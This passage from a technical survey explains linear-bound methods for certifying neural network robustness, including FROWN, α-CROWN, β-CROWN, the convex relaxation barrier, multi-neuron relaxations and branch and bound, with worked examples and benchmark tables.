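This no longer holds in general with a second hidden layer. The backward pass multiplies the slopes of one layer by the slopes of the next, and products of variables are not concave in general. The later layer's limits, l and u, also depend on the earlier layer's slopes, and they affect its upper lines through the fraction u/(u − l). The bound may therefore have several local peaks, and a gradient method can stop at one that is not the highest.

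FROWN keeps the search manageable by giving each adjustable line a single variable. For ReLU, the variable is the slope of the lower line, between 0 and 1. For sigmoid and tanh, it is the point where a tangent touches the curve. For tanh between −1 and 1, CROWN uses the upper line that starts at the left end of the curve and touches it near y = 0.46. Tangents at any point from there to y = 1 are also valid upper lines. The tangent at y = 1 is exact at the right end, where CROWN's line is 0.11 too high, but it is 0.68 too high at the left end, where CROWN's line is exact. Which line is better depends on where in the interval the worst input puts the neuron.

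Every value of the variable within its range gives a valid line, so FROWN can follow the gradient of a bound with respect to these variables and clip any value that leaves its range. In its most thorough mode, it does this for one neuron at a time. It can also optimise a layer's neurons in groups. Larger groups run faster but give looser bounds, presumably because the neurons in a group share one set of lines.

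### What FROWN gained

Lyu and colleagues compared average certified radii for randomly chosen target classes. The largest gain was on a network for Sensorless Drive Diagnosis, a dataset of electric motor measurements, where the average radius rose 93%, from 0.0782 to 0.1510. Those radii are on the scale of the motor measurements, so only the percentage gain can be compared with results on images. On CIFAR-10, the gain reached 38% for an eight-layer sigmoid network with 2,048 neurons per layer.

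Gains on ReLU networks were mostly far smaller, and in one case FROWN's radius was 0.6% below CROWN's. This can happen when the bounds don't share lines, because tightening one neuron's line can then loosen the final result. One likely reason for the smaller gains is that ReLU networks have less to adjust. A stable ReLU neuron has no relaxation, and an unstable one has a fixed upper line, while a sigmoid neuron nearly always has at least one adjustable tangent line.

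A linear programming solver usually certified larger radii than FROWN on ReLU networks, where it can use the lines 0 and y together. FROWN usually certified larger radii on sigmoid networks, because it can place its tangent at any permitted point on the curve, while a solver can use only a finite number of tangents. FROWN was faster on both, since a solver has to solve a separate program for every limit that it tightens.

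### Gradient ascent on every slope at once

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, took the idea further for ReLU networks. They made the slope of the lower line at every unstable neuron a variable, α, and adjusted all of these variables together on a graphics processor (GPU). *Beta-CROWN* (2021) uses the name α-CROWN for this method. One step of it is

new α = Π[ α + η·∇(lower bound) ]

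where the gradient is taken with respect to α, η is a step size, and Π now clips each slope to the range from 0 to 1. This is nearly the same procedure as the PGD attack, except that the attack moves the input and α-CROWN moves the lines.

In the worked network at ε = 0.85, CROWN's slope of 1 gives a bound of −0.05, which is too low to certify the ball. The gradient there is 0.5 − 0.85 = −0.35, so a gradient step of size 0.5 moves the slope to 0.825 and raises the bound to about 0.011. This certifies the ball, although the best slope would have given 0.0375. A second step overshoots to a slope of 0.65, where the bound is about −0.10, but this does no harm because the verifier has already found a proof.

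Gradient ascent can stop at any step and still give a valid lower bound, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a line that lies below the ReLU. Stopping early or settling on a poor local maximum only makes the bound weaker. *Beta-CROWN* also notes that the optimisation need not converge, as long as the parameters are valid. α-CROWN uses gradients only to choose the slopes, and minimises over the input exactly with the closed formula.

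Optimising the relaxing lines means computing the bounds repeatedly. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) presents α-CROWN as a short algorithm with T gradient steps and counts its computation as T full backward passes. If T = 0 and a rule sets every slope to 0 or 1, the algorithm reduces to DeepPoly. Xu and colleagues ran 100 steps for the first bound on each problem. If they then had to split the problem into cases, they ran up to 10 steps at a time, stopping early once the bound became positive or stopped improving.

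### How gradient ascent can beat an exact solver

With the hidden-layer limits held fixed, α-CROWN can at best match a linear programming solver. The slopes it optimises correspond to variables in the dual of the linear program, a link Wong and Kolter had used, and Xu and colleagues note that the best slopes would therefore give the same bound as the program. Gradient ascent may not find those slopes, while the solver finds the exact optimum of its problem.

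α-CROWN gains its advantage by changing those limits. It computes l and u for each hidden neuron with backward passes of their own, and those passes have slopes too. Adjusting them can narrow the interval from l to u, which lowers the neuron's upper line or makes the neuron stable, so that it needs no relaxation. A linear program can't do the same, because treating l and u as variables would put them into the fraction u/(u − l) and make the program nonlinear.

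Xu and colleagues plotted α-CROWN's bound over 200 gradient steps. With CROWN's starting slopes, the bound was much looser than the solver's, but it soon became tighter than the solver's, which still used the original hidden-layer limits. When the solver was given the improved limits, its bound was slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. Most of the gain over the solver's first bound therefore came from better hidden-layer limits, and after gradient ascent there was little left to gain at the output.

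*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit on what optimising the slopes can achieve. If the pre-activations of one layer could take any combination of values within their separate limits, filling a box, the best slopes would give the exact minimum of a weighted sum of that layer's ReLU outputs. But the box usually contains combinations that no input to the network can produce, and α-CROWN's lines have to be valid for those as well.

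### Was it the better bound or the faster hardware?

Xu and colleagues built α-CROWN for use in a complete verifier, which splits a hard problem into cases and bounds each one. They therefore measured the time taken to solve each problem, not the certified radius. Each problem was to determine whether any change within a given ℓ∞ ball could make the network assign a CIFAR-10 image to one particular wrong class. The three networks, Base, Wide and Deep, had 3,172, 6,244 and 3,756 ReLU neurons.

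The baseline was BaBSR, a verifier that bounds each case with a linear program. Xu and colleagues replaced the linear programs with CROWN-style bounds, then tested two further changes separately: optimising the slopes and processing hundreds of cases in parallel on the GPU. The table gives the average time per problem in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Method | Base, easy | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
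|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (linear programs) | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, in parallel | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimised slopes, one case at a time | 94 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Optimised slopes, in parallel | 12 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

With parallel processing but fixed slopes, the verifier could handle hundreds of cases at once, but its bounds were so loose that it was slightly slower than BaBSR. Optimising the slopes without parallel processing cut the time by a factor of 2 to 10. Doing both cut it by a factor of 44 on the easy problems and 35 on the Deep network. BaBSR timed out on 54% of the Deep problems, compared with 1.6% for the full method.

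On the easy problems, the full method went through more cases than BaBSR, an average of 2,589 against 585, but each case took about five milliseconds instead of nearly a second. It was still significantly faster than BaBSR when Xu and colleagues ran it on a single processor core without a GPU, so part of the speedup came from avoiding the solver.

Xu and colleagues' verifier had a much smaller lead over a GPU method based on Lagrangian decomposition, which also avoided linear programs. It was 2.8 times as fast on the Deep network and 1.4 times as fast on the Wide one, but on the hard Base problems the two took almost the same time (634 and 628 seconds). The large speedups in the table are therefore over verifiers that depended on a linear programming solver, the usual design at the time.

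### Optimising the lines for newer activation functions

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions such as GELU and Swish instead of ReLU. These functions dip slightly below zero before they rise, so the rules for S-shaped curves don't apply. Researchers must derive a family of valid lines for each new function before a verifier can optimise over them. Alternatively, software can break the function into simpler pieces and relax each one, but this may loosen the bound.

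Kern and colleagues found a more general construction, which they call SLiR. It accepts any slope m and then shifts the line upwards until it clears the curve f:

b(m) = the largest value of f(y) − m·y for y between l and u

The line m·y + b(m) is then an upper bound, and taking the smallest value instead gives a lower bound. For ReLU between −1 and 1, a slope of 0.5 gives b = 0.5, which is CROWN's usual upper line. A slope of 0 gives b = 1, which is the flat line from the earlier example.

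For sigmoid and tanh, a formula locates the few points where the largest value can occur. Where no formula exists, SLiR encloses the function between two chains of straight segments, which it computes once before the gradient steps begin and reuses at every step. Earlier methods that established validity by sampling or by an exhaustive check would have had to repeat that work for every slope.

Kern and colleagues report that SLiR verified up to 7.8 times as many properties as existing methods. Its starting lines for GELU and tanh were also better than the hand-made ones in α-CROWN's software. For the functions that both tools support, SLiR implements the relaxations in 154 lines of code, compared with 1,340 for α-CROWN.

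### How much depends on the implementation?

The usual implementation of α-CROWN is the Python library auto_LiRPA. It computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two verifiers in 2024 and 2025 at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. LeCates and Wu wrote Luna, the first implementation in C++, partly because verifiers in other languages have trouble calling Python code. They also document several decisions that the published algorithm leaves open.

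One choice is how many slopes to keep. Luna keeps a separate set for each backward pass, whether the pass starts from the output or a hidden layer, and it optimises the output's lower and upper bounds separately. This gives up almost all of what Lyu and colleagues call self-consistency. LeCates and Wu found that sharing slopes between the lower and upper bounds often gives less precise results.

Luna's gradient steps adjust the hidden-layer slopes only to improve the final bound, so a step may loosen a hidden neuron's limits if that raises the final bound at the time. Looser limits can make more neurons unstable in later layers and leave the search worse off. Luna therefore stores the tightest limits found so far and uses them whenever a new step gives wider ones. It still computes the gradient as if it had used the new limits, because otherwise the gradient would be zero whenever it used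 the stored ones, and the slopes that determine those limits could never recover.

LeCates and Wu compared the two tools on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 gradient steps each. They measured the average width of the interval between the lower and upper output bounds, where narrower is better. On ordinary processors, Luna's intervals were narrower on five sets, equal on four, and wider on two, by 0.22% and 0.05%. Its largest advantage was about 10%, on networks that approximate controllers, and most differences were under 3%. LeCates and Wu did not report how many more properties could be proved with the narrower intervals.

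Some of the differences come from the non-convex search. On two properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where the competing outputs are very close together, the bound hardly changes near its peak, and small differences in the order of operations led the two tools to different local peaks.

The difference in speed was larger. On a GPU, Luna was roughly 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast as auto_LiRPA on every set. On CPUs, with five minutes allowed per problem, Luna finished 170 of 200 problems on a set of CIFAR-100 image classifiers, while auto_LiRPA finished 100.

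On small networks, however, much of the saving is start-up time, which LeCates and Wu measured at 0.53 seconds for Luna and about 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA. Subtracting that difference from the processor timings would put auto_LiRPA ahead on five of the 11 sets. Start-up time matters much less when a verifier loads the tool once to bound thousands of cases than when a program launches it for every problem.

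## Why does relaxing each neuron separately leave a gap?

Optimising the slopes raised the worked network's certified radius to 0.90, but its true radius is 1.6. CROWN and α-CROWN use one lower line per neuron in each backward pass, while a linear programming solver can use both extreme lower lines at once. That gives the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. (A region is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.) For an unstable neuron with pre-activation y and output h, the region consists of all points with

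h ≥ 0, h ≥ y and h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

These lines form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

In the worked network, the extra line changes nothing. The margin is g(x) = 0.3 + h₁ − 1.5·h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5) and h₂ = ReLU(x). Once ε passes 0.5, the lowest margin that the linear program allows at a given x is

0.3 + max(0, x + 0.5) − 0.75(x + ε)

This expression falls until x = −0.5 and rises afterwards. Its minimum is 0.675 − 0.75ε, the same bound that the best single slope gave, so the program also stops certifying at a radius of 0.90. At that radius, its solution is x = −0.5, h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.2, although the real second neuron outputs 0 at that input.

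Each of those outputs can occur on its own, since the first neuron outputs 0 whenever x is at most −0.5 and the second outputs 0.2 when x = 0.2. But they can't occur together, because at x = 0.2 the first neuron outputs 0.7. The program still allows the pair because each triangle relates one neuron's output only to that neuron's own pre-activation, and no constraint relates h₁ directly to h₂.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in a real network. The program's solution can put each neuron at the point in its triangle that lowers the margin most, even if no input produces that combination of outputs. The error also builds up with depth, since loose bounds in one layer widen the triangles in the next.

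### The limit on all such methods

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and the Wong–Kolter dual into one framework. Each method encloses every nonlinear function in a convex region, then either solves the resulting problem or computes a lower bound on it that takes less computation. For ReLU, the smallest possible region is the triangle. The best bound in the framework therefore comes from a linear program that uses triangles throughout and computes each l and u with its own linear program. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

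α-CROWN is subject to it too, because it can't beat a solver that also finds the best possible limits for every hidden neuron.

A different kind of dual is subject to the same barrier. It starts from the exact problem, without relaxing any neuron, and attaches an adjustable penalty to each equation that defines the network. Salman and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, even the best penalties give exactly the same bound as the triangle program. A corresponding result holds for sigmoid, tanh and several other functions, with the tightest convex regions in place of the triangles.

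### Twenty-two CPU-years of linear programs

Salman and colleagues computed this limit to find out how much it matters in practice. They estimated that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 linear programs for ten images, which would take one machine about 11 days at 10 seconds per program. They ran roughly 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years in total.

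They tested fully connected and convolutional networks trained normally, on adversarial examples from PGD, or to improve the Wong–Kolter bound. They also ran an exact solver on small MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. The solver represents each unstable neuron's on-off state with a variable that must be 0 or 1. The table gives percentages of test images for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, using ℓ∞ balls.

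| Training and ε | Survived PGD | Proved by exact solver | Proved by triangle program | Proved by Wong–Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 90 | 87 | 74 | 65 |
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 80 | 51 | 34 | 24 |
| PGD examples, 0.1 | 84 | 66 | 38 | 29 |
| Wong–Kolter, 0.1 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 82 |

In the first row, the exact solver proved 87% of the images robust and the triangle program only 74%, so at least 13% of the images were robust but the relaxation could not prove it. In the second and third rows, the exact solver ran out of time on many images, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the relaxation. The gap is small in the last row because training had made the network easy to bound.

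A second experiment measured certified radii, on only ten images per dataset because of the computation required. For MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the triangle program's average radius was 5% to 43% larger than Wong and Kolter's. The adversarial examples that PGD found were still 1.6 to 4.9 times as far away as the program's radius. On a small convolutional network with ordinary training, for example, the certified radius rose from 3.8 grey levels to 4.8, while PGD's adversarial examples were 13.4 away. For CIFAR-10 networks, the adversarial examples were 1.4 to 2.4 times as far away as the certified radius.

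These results show that choosing better lines can't yield much larger certified radii on these networks, because no choice of lines can certify more than the triangle program allows. They don't show how far the program's radii were from the true ones, because PGD gives only an upper limit on the minimum adversarial distortion. The search for the program's radius also stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the Wong–Kolter radius, so the gains may be slightly understated. The barrier doesn't apply to methods that split a problem into cases, or to relaxations that link neurons, including semidefinite ones.

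### Using all of a neuron's inputs

One way past the barrier still handles one neuron at a time but keeps the neuron's inputs separate. This can give a tighter region than the triangle, which depends only on the pre-activation, a single number that combines all of the inputs.

The maximum of two numbers shows the difference. If p and q each lie between 0 and 1, then

max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q)

The pre-activation p − q lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle's upper line is (p − q + 1)/2. At p = q = 1, this line allows the neuron to output 0.5, and adding q gives an upper bound of 1.5 on a maximum that never exceeds 1. But the neuron's output is also at most 1 − q, because p is at most 1. Adding q to 1 − q gives the exact bound of 1.

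Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, derived all the inequalities of this kind for any ReLU neuron whose inputs each have a known range. Suppose the neuron has inputs zᵢ with weights wᵢ. For each input, let lowᵢ be the end of its range that makes the pre-activation smaller, and highᵢ the other end. For any set I of inputs, let S(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all the others are at their high ends. Now choose a set I and one further input k such that S(I) is at least zero but adding k to the set makes it negative. The neuron's output h then satisfies

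h ≤ (sum over i in I of wᵢ(zᵢ − lowᵢ)) + S(I)·(z_k − low_k)/(high_k − low_k)

In the example, taking I = {q} and k = p gives h ≤ 1 − q. The inequalities of this form, together with the two lower lines, describe the smallest convex region for the neuron and its inputs. At some points, this region's upper limit is below the triangle's by an amount proportional to the number of inputs.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, too many to write down. But a solver needs only the few that exclude its current solution, and the tightest one at any point is easy to find. The solver ranks the inputs by how far each is from its low end, as a fraction of its range. It then adds them to I in that order, smallest first, until the next would make S(I) negative. That next input is k. With a refinement that avoids a full sort, the search takes time proportional to the number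 of inputs.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. OptC2V solves the triangle program, then for three rounds adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solves again. FastC2V works without a solver. It makes a backward pass like CROWN's, runs forward through the relaxed network to recover a value for every neuron, replaces each upper line that a tighter inequality can improve on, and repeats the backward pass.

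They tested both on the first 1,000 test images, leaving out those the network misclassified. The table gives the number certified on five of the seven networks, along with published counts for kPoly, a verifier that constrains small groups of neurons jointly. The first two networks are fully connected, with layers of 100 and 200 neurons.

| Network and ε (ℓ∞) | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | kPoly | Survived attack |
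|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100, 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200, 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks, and did so faster. The exception was the large convolutional network, which had been through certified training. On the 9 × 200 network, FastC2V took 57 seconds per image, compared with 2,825 for the triangle program. One well-chosen upper line therefore often helped more than a second lower line. OptC2V certified the most images of the four methods tested, and took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long as the triangle program. On the 6 × 100 network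 it certified more than twice as many images as the triangle program, but it failed to certify another 413 images that the attack could not break.

In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) made the same inequalities practical on GPUs. They worked with the dual problem, where each inequality becomes a variable. Their first solver, Active Set, starts with only the variables for the triangle relaxation and gradually adds those for the most violated inequalities, so its memory use grows as its bound improves. The second, Saddle Point, uses memory proportional only to the number of neurons, but it may search a smaller part of the dual and so miss the best bound. Both can stop at any step with a valid bound. De Palma and colleagues report better bounds than a commercial solver's in about a tenth of the time.

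De Palma and colleagues also found a weakness in the original formulation. It used the range of each input but not the neuron's own limits, l and u, which can be much narrower than the input ranges imply. Without those limits, the supposedly tighter relaxation could give a looser bound than the triangle, so they put the limits back.

### Constraints on groups of neurons

None of these inequalities would help the worked network, where each neuron has only one input. Its error comes from the impossible pair h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 0.2, and excluding that pair takes a constraint on both neurons. Comparing the two outputs over the ball gives one:

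h₂ ≤ h₁·ε/(ε + 0.5)

The ratio of h₂ to h₁ is highest at x = ε, where the two sides are equal. Substituting this limit into the margin gives

g(x) ≥ 0.3 + h₁·(1 − ε)/(1 + 2ε)

For ε between 0.5 and 1, the last term is never negative, so the bound is 0.3. For larger ε, the right-hand side is lowest when h₁ is at its maximum, ε + 0.5, and the bound becomes 0.8 − 0.5ε. This reaches zero at ε = 1.6, so a single joint constraint raises the certified radius from 0.90 to its true value of 1.6.

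kPoly finds such constraints systematically. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the framework behind it, k-ReLU, which divides a layer into separate groups of k neurons. Within a group, each on-off pattern turns the neurons into linear functions and gives one convex piece. The relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains all the pieces. With k neurons there are up to 2ᵏ patterns, so a group of three has eight, while relaxing a whole layer of 100 neurons jointly could involve 2¹⁰⁰.

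On the 6 × 100 network, kPoly certified 441 images, more than twice as many as the triangle program did. Its published average times ranged from 40 seconds to 8 minutes per image, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran their tests on different hardware. kPoly certified more images than OptC2V on two of the seven networks and fewer on the other five. The two methods correct different errors, and Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining them. PRIMA, a 2022 successor to kPoly, approximates the joint regions so that it can handle larger problems.

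Joint constraints may be worth computing for only a few neurons. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select two or three neurons from one layer and relax the rest separately. They score each neuron by how much the network's output could still vary once that neuron's on-off state is fixed, an idea adapted from methods for choosing which neuron to split. Each joint constraint limits a sum or difference of the selected neurons' outputs, after subtracting a multiple of each neuron's pre-activation. Two neurons need 4 sign patterns and three need 20. To tighten a constraint, the method bounds it separately for each combination of on-off states and keeps the weakest bound, which holds in every case.

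Shmuel and Katz added this step to Marabou, a complete verifier, and used it only for the first round of bounds. They compared it with DeepPoly's bounds and with their own version that relaxes nearly all neurons in groups, using a time limit of just under four hours per problem.

| First round of bounds | Solved, of 344 | Average seconds per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 |
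| Joint constraints on a few neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Joint constraints on nearly all neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

Most of the improvement over DeepPoly came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where the number of problems solved rose from 33 to 98 out of 100. On another network, both methods solved 18 of 36. Relaxing nearly all neurons jointly was usually too slow, but on one network with multiplication and softmax layers it solved all 36 problems, compared with 29 for the partial method. All the networks were small MNIST classifiers, and 144 of the 344 problems used the same test image. The results support selecting neurons carefully, but they don't show how the method compares with α-CROWN or PRIMA.

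### Which functions can a relaxation bound exactly?

The same function can be written as many different ReLU networks, and some are easier to bound than others. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* therefore asks whether a function has any network at all for which a relaxation gives the exact minimum and maximum on every input box. For piecewise-linear functions of one input, the answers are:

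- IBP can be exact for every function that never changes direction, but not for every convex one.
- DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can be exact for all of those and for all convex functions.
- A joint relaxation of all the neurons in a layer can be exact for every such function, using a network with one hidden layer.

The triangle relaxation also allows more ways to build the network. A convex function with n straight pieces can be written with n − 1 neurons plus a linear term, where each neuron is active either to the left or to the right of its breakpoint. The triangle is exact for all 2ⁿ⁻¹ resulting networks, whereas DeepPoly with its lower slope fixed at 0 is exact for only one network of a closely related form.

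With two inputs, the triangle relaxation fails to give exact bounds even for max(p, q), although the function's maximum over a box is just its value at the box's upper corner. The 1.5 computed earlier came from one network, but the theorem covers every finite ReLU network that computes max(p, q).

The proof uses a region around a point where p = q, small enough that every neuron is either stable on it or switches exactly on the line p = q. Merging all the neurons that switch there into one doesn't loosen the triangle bound, and it leaves q + ReLU(p − q). After rescaling, this is the network with the bound of 1.5, so extra layers can't remove the error.

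A joint relaxation of a whole layer can be exact for max(p, q), but it has limits of its own. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a small example. The first part of their network maps a square of inputs to pairs (a, b) in which neither number is negative. Every reachable pair either has a + b ≤ 1 or lies on one of the axes, at a distance of up to 2 from the origin. The rest of the network computes

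|a − 1| + |b − 1|

The function's true minimum is 1. But (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both reachable, so any convex region that contains every reachable pair must also contain the midpoint of these two, (1, 1), where the function is 0. Even relaxing every neuron in the layer jointly doesn't exclude (1, 1), although it can never occur. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem either. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, Mao and colleagues construct a network for which relaxing that fraction jointly still leaves a gap. They insert extra layers that pass their inputs along unchanged, until two parts of the network are too far apart for any one constraint to cover both. They call this limit the universal convex barrier, and they formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks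 each step. Relaxing all the layers jointly would be exact, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than the original verification problem. Like the hardness results for exact verification, the barrier concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of the error on a typical trained network.

They also prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent version for which the joint relaxation of each layer is exact on a given input region. Their construction appends layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so building it requires knowing the values that a verifier is meant to compute.

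Dividing the input region is more practical. The joint relaxation is exact on any part that remains convex as it passes through every layer. A verifier that uses single-neuron relaxations may have to keep dividing until no unstable neurons remain, while one that uses the joint relaxation can sometimes stop earlier. In the worst case, the joint relaxation needs no more parts than single-neuron relaxations do, and Mao and colleagues give an example where it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. However, each part can take much longer to bound, because the best joint relaxation of a large layer is slow to compute.

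## How do case splits and cutting planes close the gap?

Without joint constraints, the linear bounds on the worked network stop at a radius of 0.90, because the relaxation lets the second neuron output 0.2 at an input where it really outputs zero. A verifier can remove that error by treating positive and negative values of x separately. The margin is g(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.5) − 1.5·ReLU(x), and the two halves of the ball give:

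- If x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and g(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x. The lowest value in the ball is 0.8 − 0.5ε.
- If x ≤ 0, the second neuron is off and g(x) = 0.3 + ReLU(x + 0.5), which is at least 0.3.

Every input in the ball is in one of the two halves, so the margin is positive throughout the ball for every ε below 1.6. One split therefore raises the certified radius from 0.90 to the true value of 1.6.

The first neuron is still unstable in the left half, but the verifier doesn't need to split it, because a lower line of slope 0 already gives a bound of 0.3. For ε between 0.8 and 1, CROWN's area rule would choose slope 1 there instead. The bound would then be 0.8 − ε, which isn't positive, so the verifier would have to split again.

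### Bound, split, repeat

Branch and bound turns this idea into an algorithm:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is finished.
2. Otherwise, choose an unstable neuron and create two cases, one where its pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The neuron is linear in each case and needs no relaxation.
3. Bound both cases, and discard any case whose bound is positive.
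4. Split the remaining cases on further neurons until none remains or time runs out.

The cases form a tree, with the original problem at its root. Once a case fixes the state of every unstable neuron, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact minimum. If that minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a real adversarial example, so the method is complete. If the verifier stops early, the lowest bound among the open cases is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

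For networks with few inputs, such as controllers, verifiers often split the input box into smaller boxes instead. Li and colleagues note that a GPU can bound tens of thousands of these boxes at once.

With n unstable neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, and n grows with the radius ε. In an ℓ∞ ball, a first-layer neuron with weights w and pre-activation y₀ at the original input becomes unstable once ε‖w‖₁ exceeds |y₀| and remains unstable at every larger ε. A larger ball also lowers the bound at the root, so each branch needs more splits before its bound turns positive. If every branch needs d splits, the tree ends in 2ᵈ cases. A tighter bound that removes one split from every branch would halve that number, which is why verifiers use so much computation to bound each case.

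### How a split enters the backward pass

In the worked example, the second neuron's pre-activation is x itself, so the split cuts the ball in half. A hidden neuron's pre-activation usually depends on many inputs, and the part of the ball where it is positive can have a complicated shape. CROWN's closed formula minimizes a linear function over a ball and doesn't apply to such a region. A linear programming solver can add the split as a constraint, but it is slow. Xu and colleagues' verifier made each split neuron linear but otherwise ignored the constraint, which made its bounds somewhat looser.

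β-CROWN, which *Beta-CROWN* introduced, keeps the closed formula and adds the constraint to the function being minimised. Suppose the backward pass has reached a split neuron with pre-activation y, and the margin is at least c·y plus terms for the other neurons. In the case y ≥ 0, β-CROWN subtracts β·y for some number β ≥ 0:

c·y + other terms ≥ (c − β)·y + other terms

This inequality holds throughout the case, because β·y is never negative there. In the case y ≤ 0, the neuron outputs zero and c is 0. β-CROWN then adds β·y, which is never positive in that case:

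other terms ≥ β·y + other terms

The pass continues to the input with the new coefficient, and the closed formula gives the minimum over the whole ball. That minimum can't be higher than the minimum over the part of the ball that the case covers, so every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound. Setting β = 0 gives CROWN's bound. A positive β raises the function at inputs that violate the split, so the minimum is less likely to fall there. It also lowers the function at inputs that satisfy the split, so a very large β usually loosens the bound.

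The full bound for a case in an ℓp ball is

margin ≥ max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 0 of [ A·x₀ + d − ε‖A‖q ]

where A and d now depend on both the slopes α and the multipliers β. β-CROWN adjusts them together by gradient ascent and resets any negative β to zero. As with α-CROWN, the search can stop at any step without making the proof unsound. With the hidden-layer limits held fixed, the best α and β give exactly the bound that a linear program with the triangle relaxation and the split constraints would give.

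For the split on x, the best β is zero in both halves. If x ≥ 0 and the first neuron's lower line has slope 1, the bound is 0.8 − (0.5 + β)ε, so raising β lowers it. The minimum is already at x = ε, which satisfies the split.

Splitting on the first neuron gives β some work to do. In the case x + 0.5 ≥ 0, with the second neuron's limits still at −ε and ε, the margin satisfies

g(x) ≥ 0.8 − 0.75ε + 0.25x − β(x + 0.5)

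With β = 0, the minimum over the ball is 0.8 − ε, at x = −ε, which violates the split for any ε above 0.5. With β = 0.25, x cancels and the bound is 0.675 − 0.75ε. At ε = 0.85, the multiplier raises the bound from −0.05 to 0.0375, which proves the case.

The multipliers also expose cases that contain no input at all. Splitting on both neurons creates a case with x + 0.5 ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0, which is impossible. The margin formula for that case is 0.3 − 1.5x, and CROWN's minimum over the ball is 0.3 − 1.5ε. This is negative once ε exceeds 0.2, and there is no neuron left to split, so a verifier that relied on CROWN alone would be stuck. β-CROWN has two multipliers here:

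0.3 − 1.5x + β₁(x + 0.5) − β₂x

Setting β₁ = β₂ + 1.5 cancels x and leaves 0.3 + 0.5β₁, which grows without limit as β₁ increases, so the verifier can discard the case. Earlier verifiers built on CROWN needed a linear programming solver to detect such contradictions and were incomplete without one.

### What β-CROWN gained in 2021

*Beta-CROWN* compared verifiers on the Base, Wide and Deep networks that Xu and colleagues used, with 100 properties per network and the same one-hour limit. The table gives the average time, counting a timeout as an hour, and the share of properties that timed out. BaBSR is the name of both a verifier and its rule for choosing which neurons to split, and FSB is a later rule.

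| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | Cases per property, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR (linear programs) | 2,368 s, 36% | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% | 1,021 |
| Xu and colleagues | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% | 119,523 |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR's rule | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% | 509,609 |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% | 208,018 |

β-CROWN with FSB reduced the average times of the verifier based on linear programs by factors of 20, 37 and 483. The first two factors probably understate the difference, since BaBSR's unfinished runs count as only an hour each. The factors also combine the effects of three changes: a different way to bound each case, a GPU and a better splitting rule. The third row uses the same splitting rule as the first, and its times are still shorter by factors of about 10, 24 and 450.

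β-CROWN also certified more images than kPoly or OptC2V when it was stopped early. On the 6 × 100 MNIST network, it certified 699 of the first 1,000 test images, compared with 441 for kPoly. For such small fully connected networks, it spent most of its time budget on an exact solver that tightened some hidden-layer limits before the search began. On the small convolutional MNIST network, it certified 727 images in about 7 seconds each. PGD attacks failed on 732 images, so at most five remained undecided.

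### Which neuron should be split?

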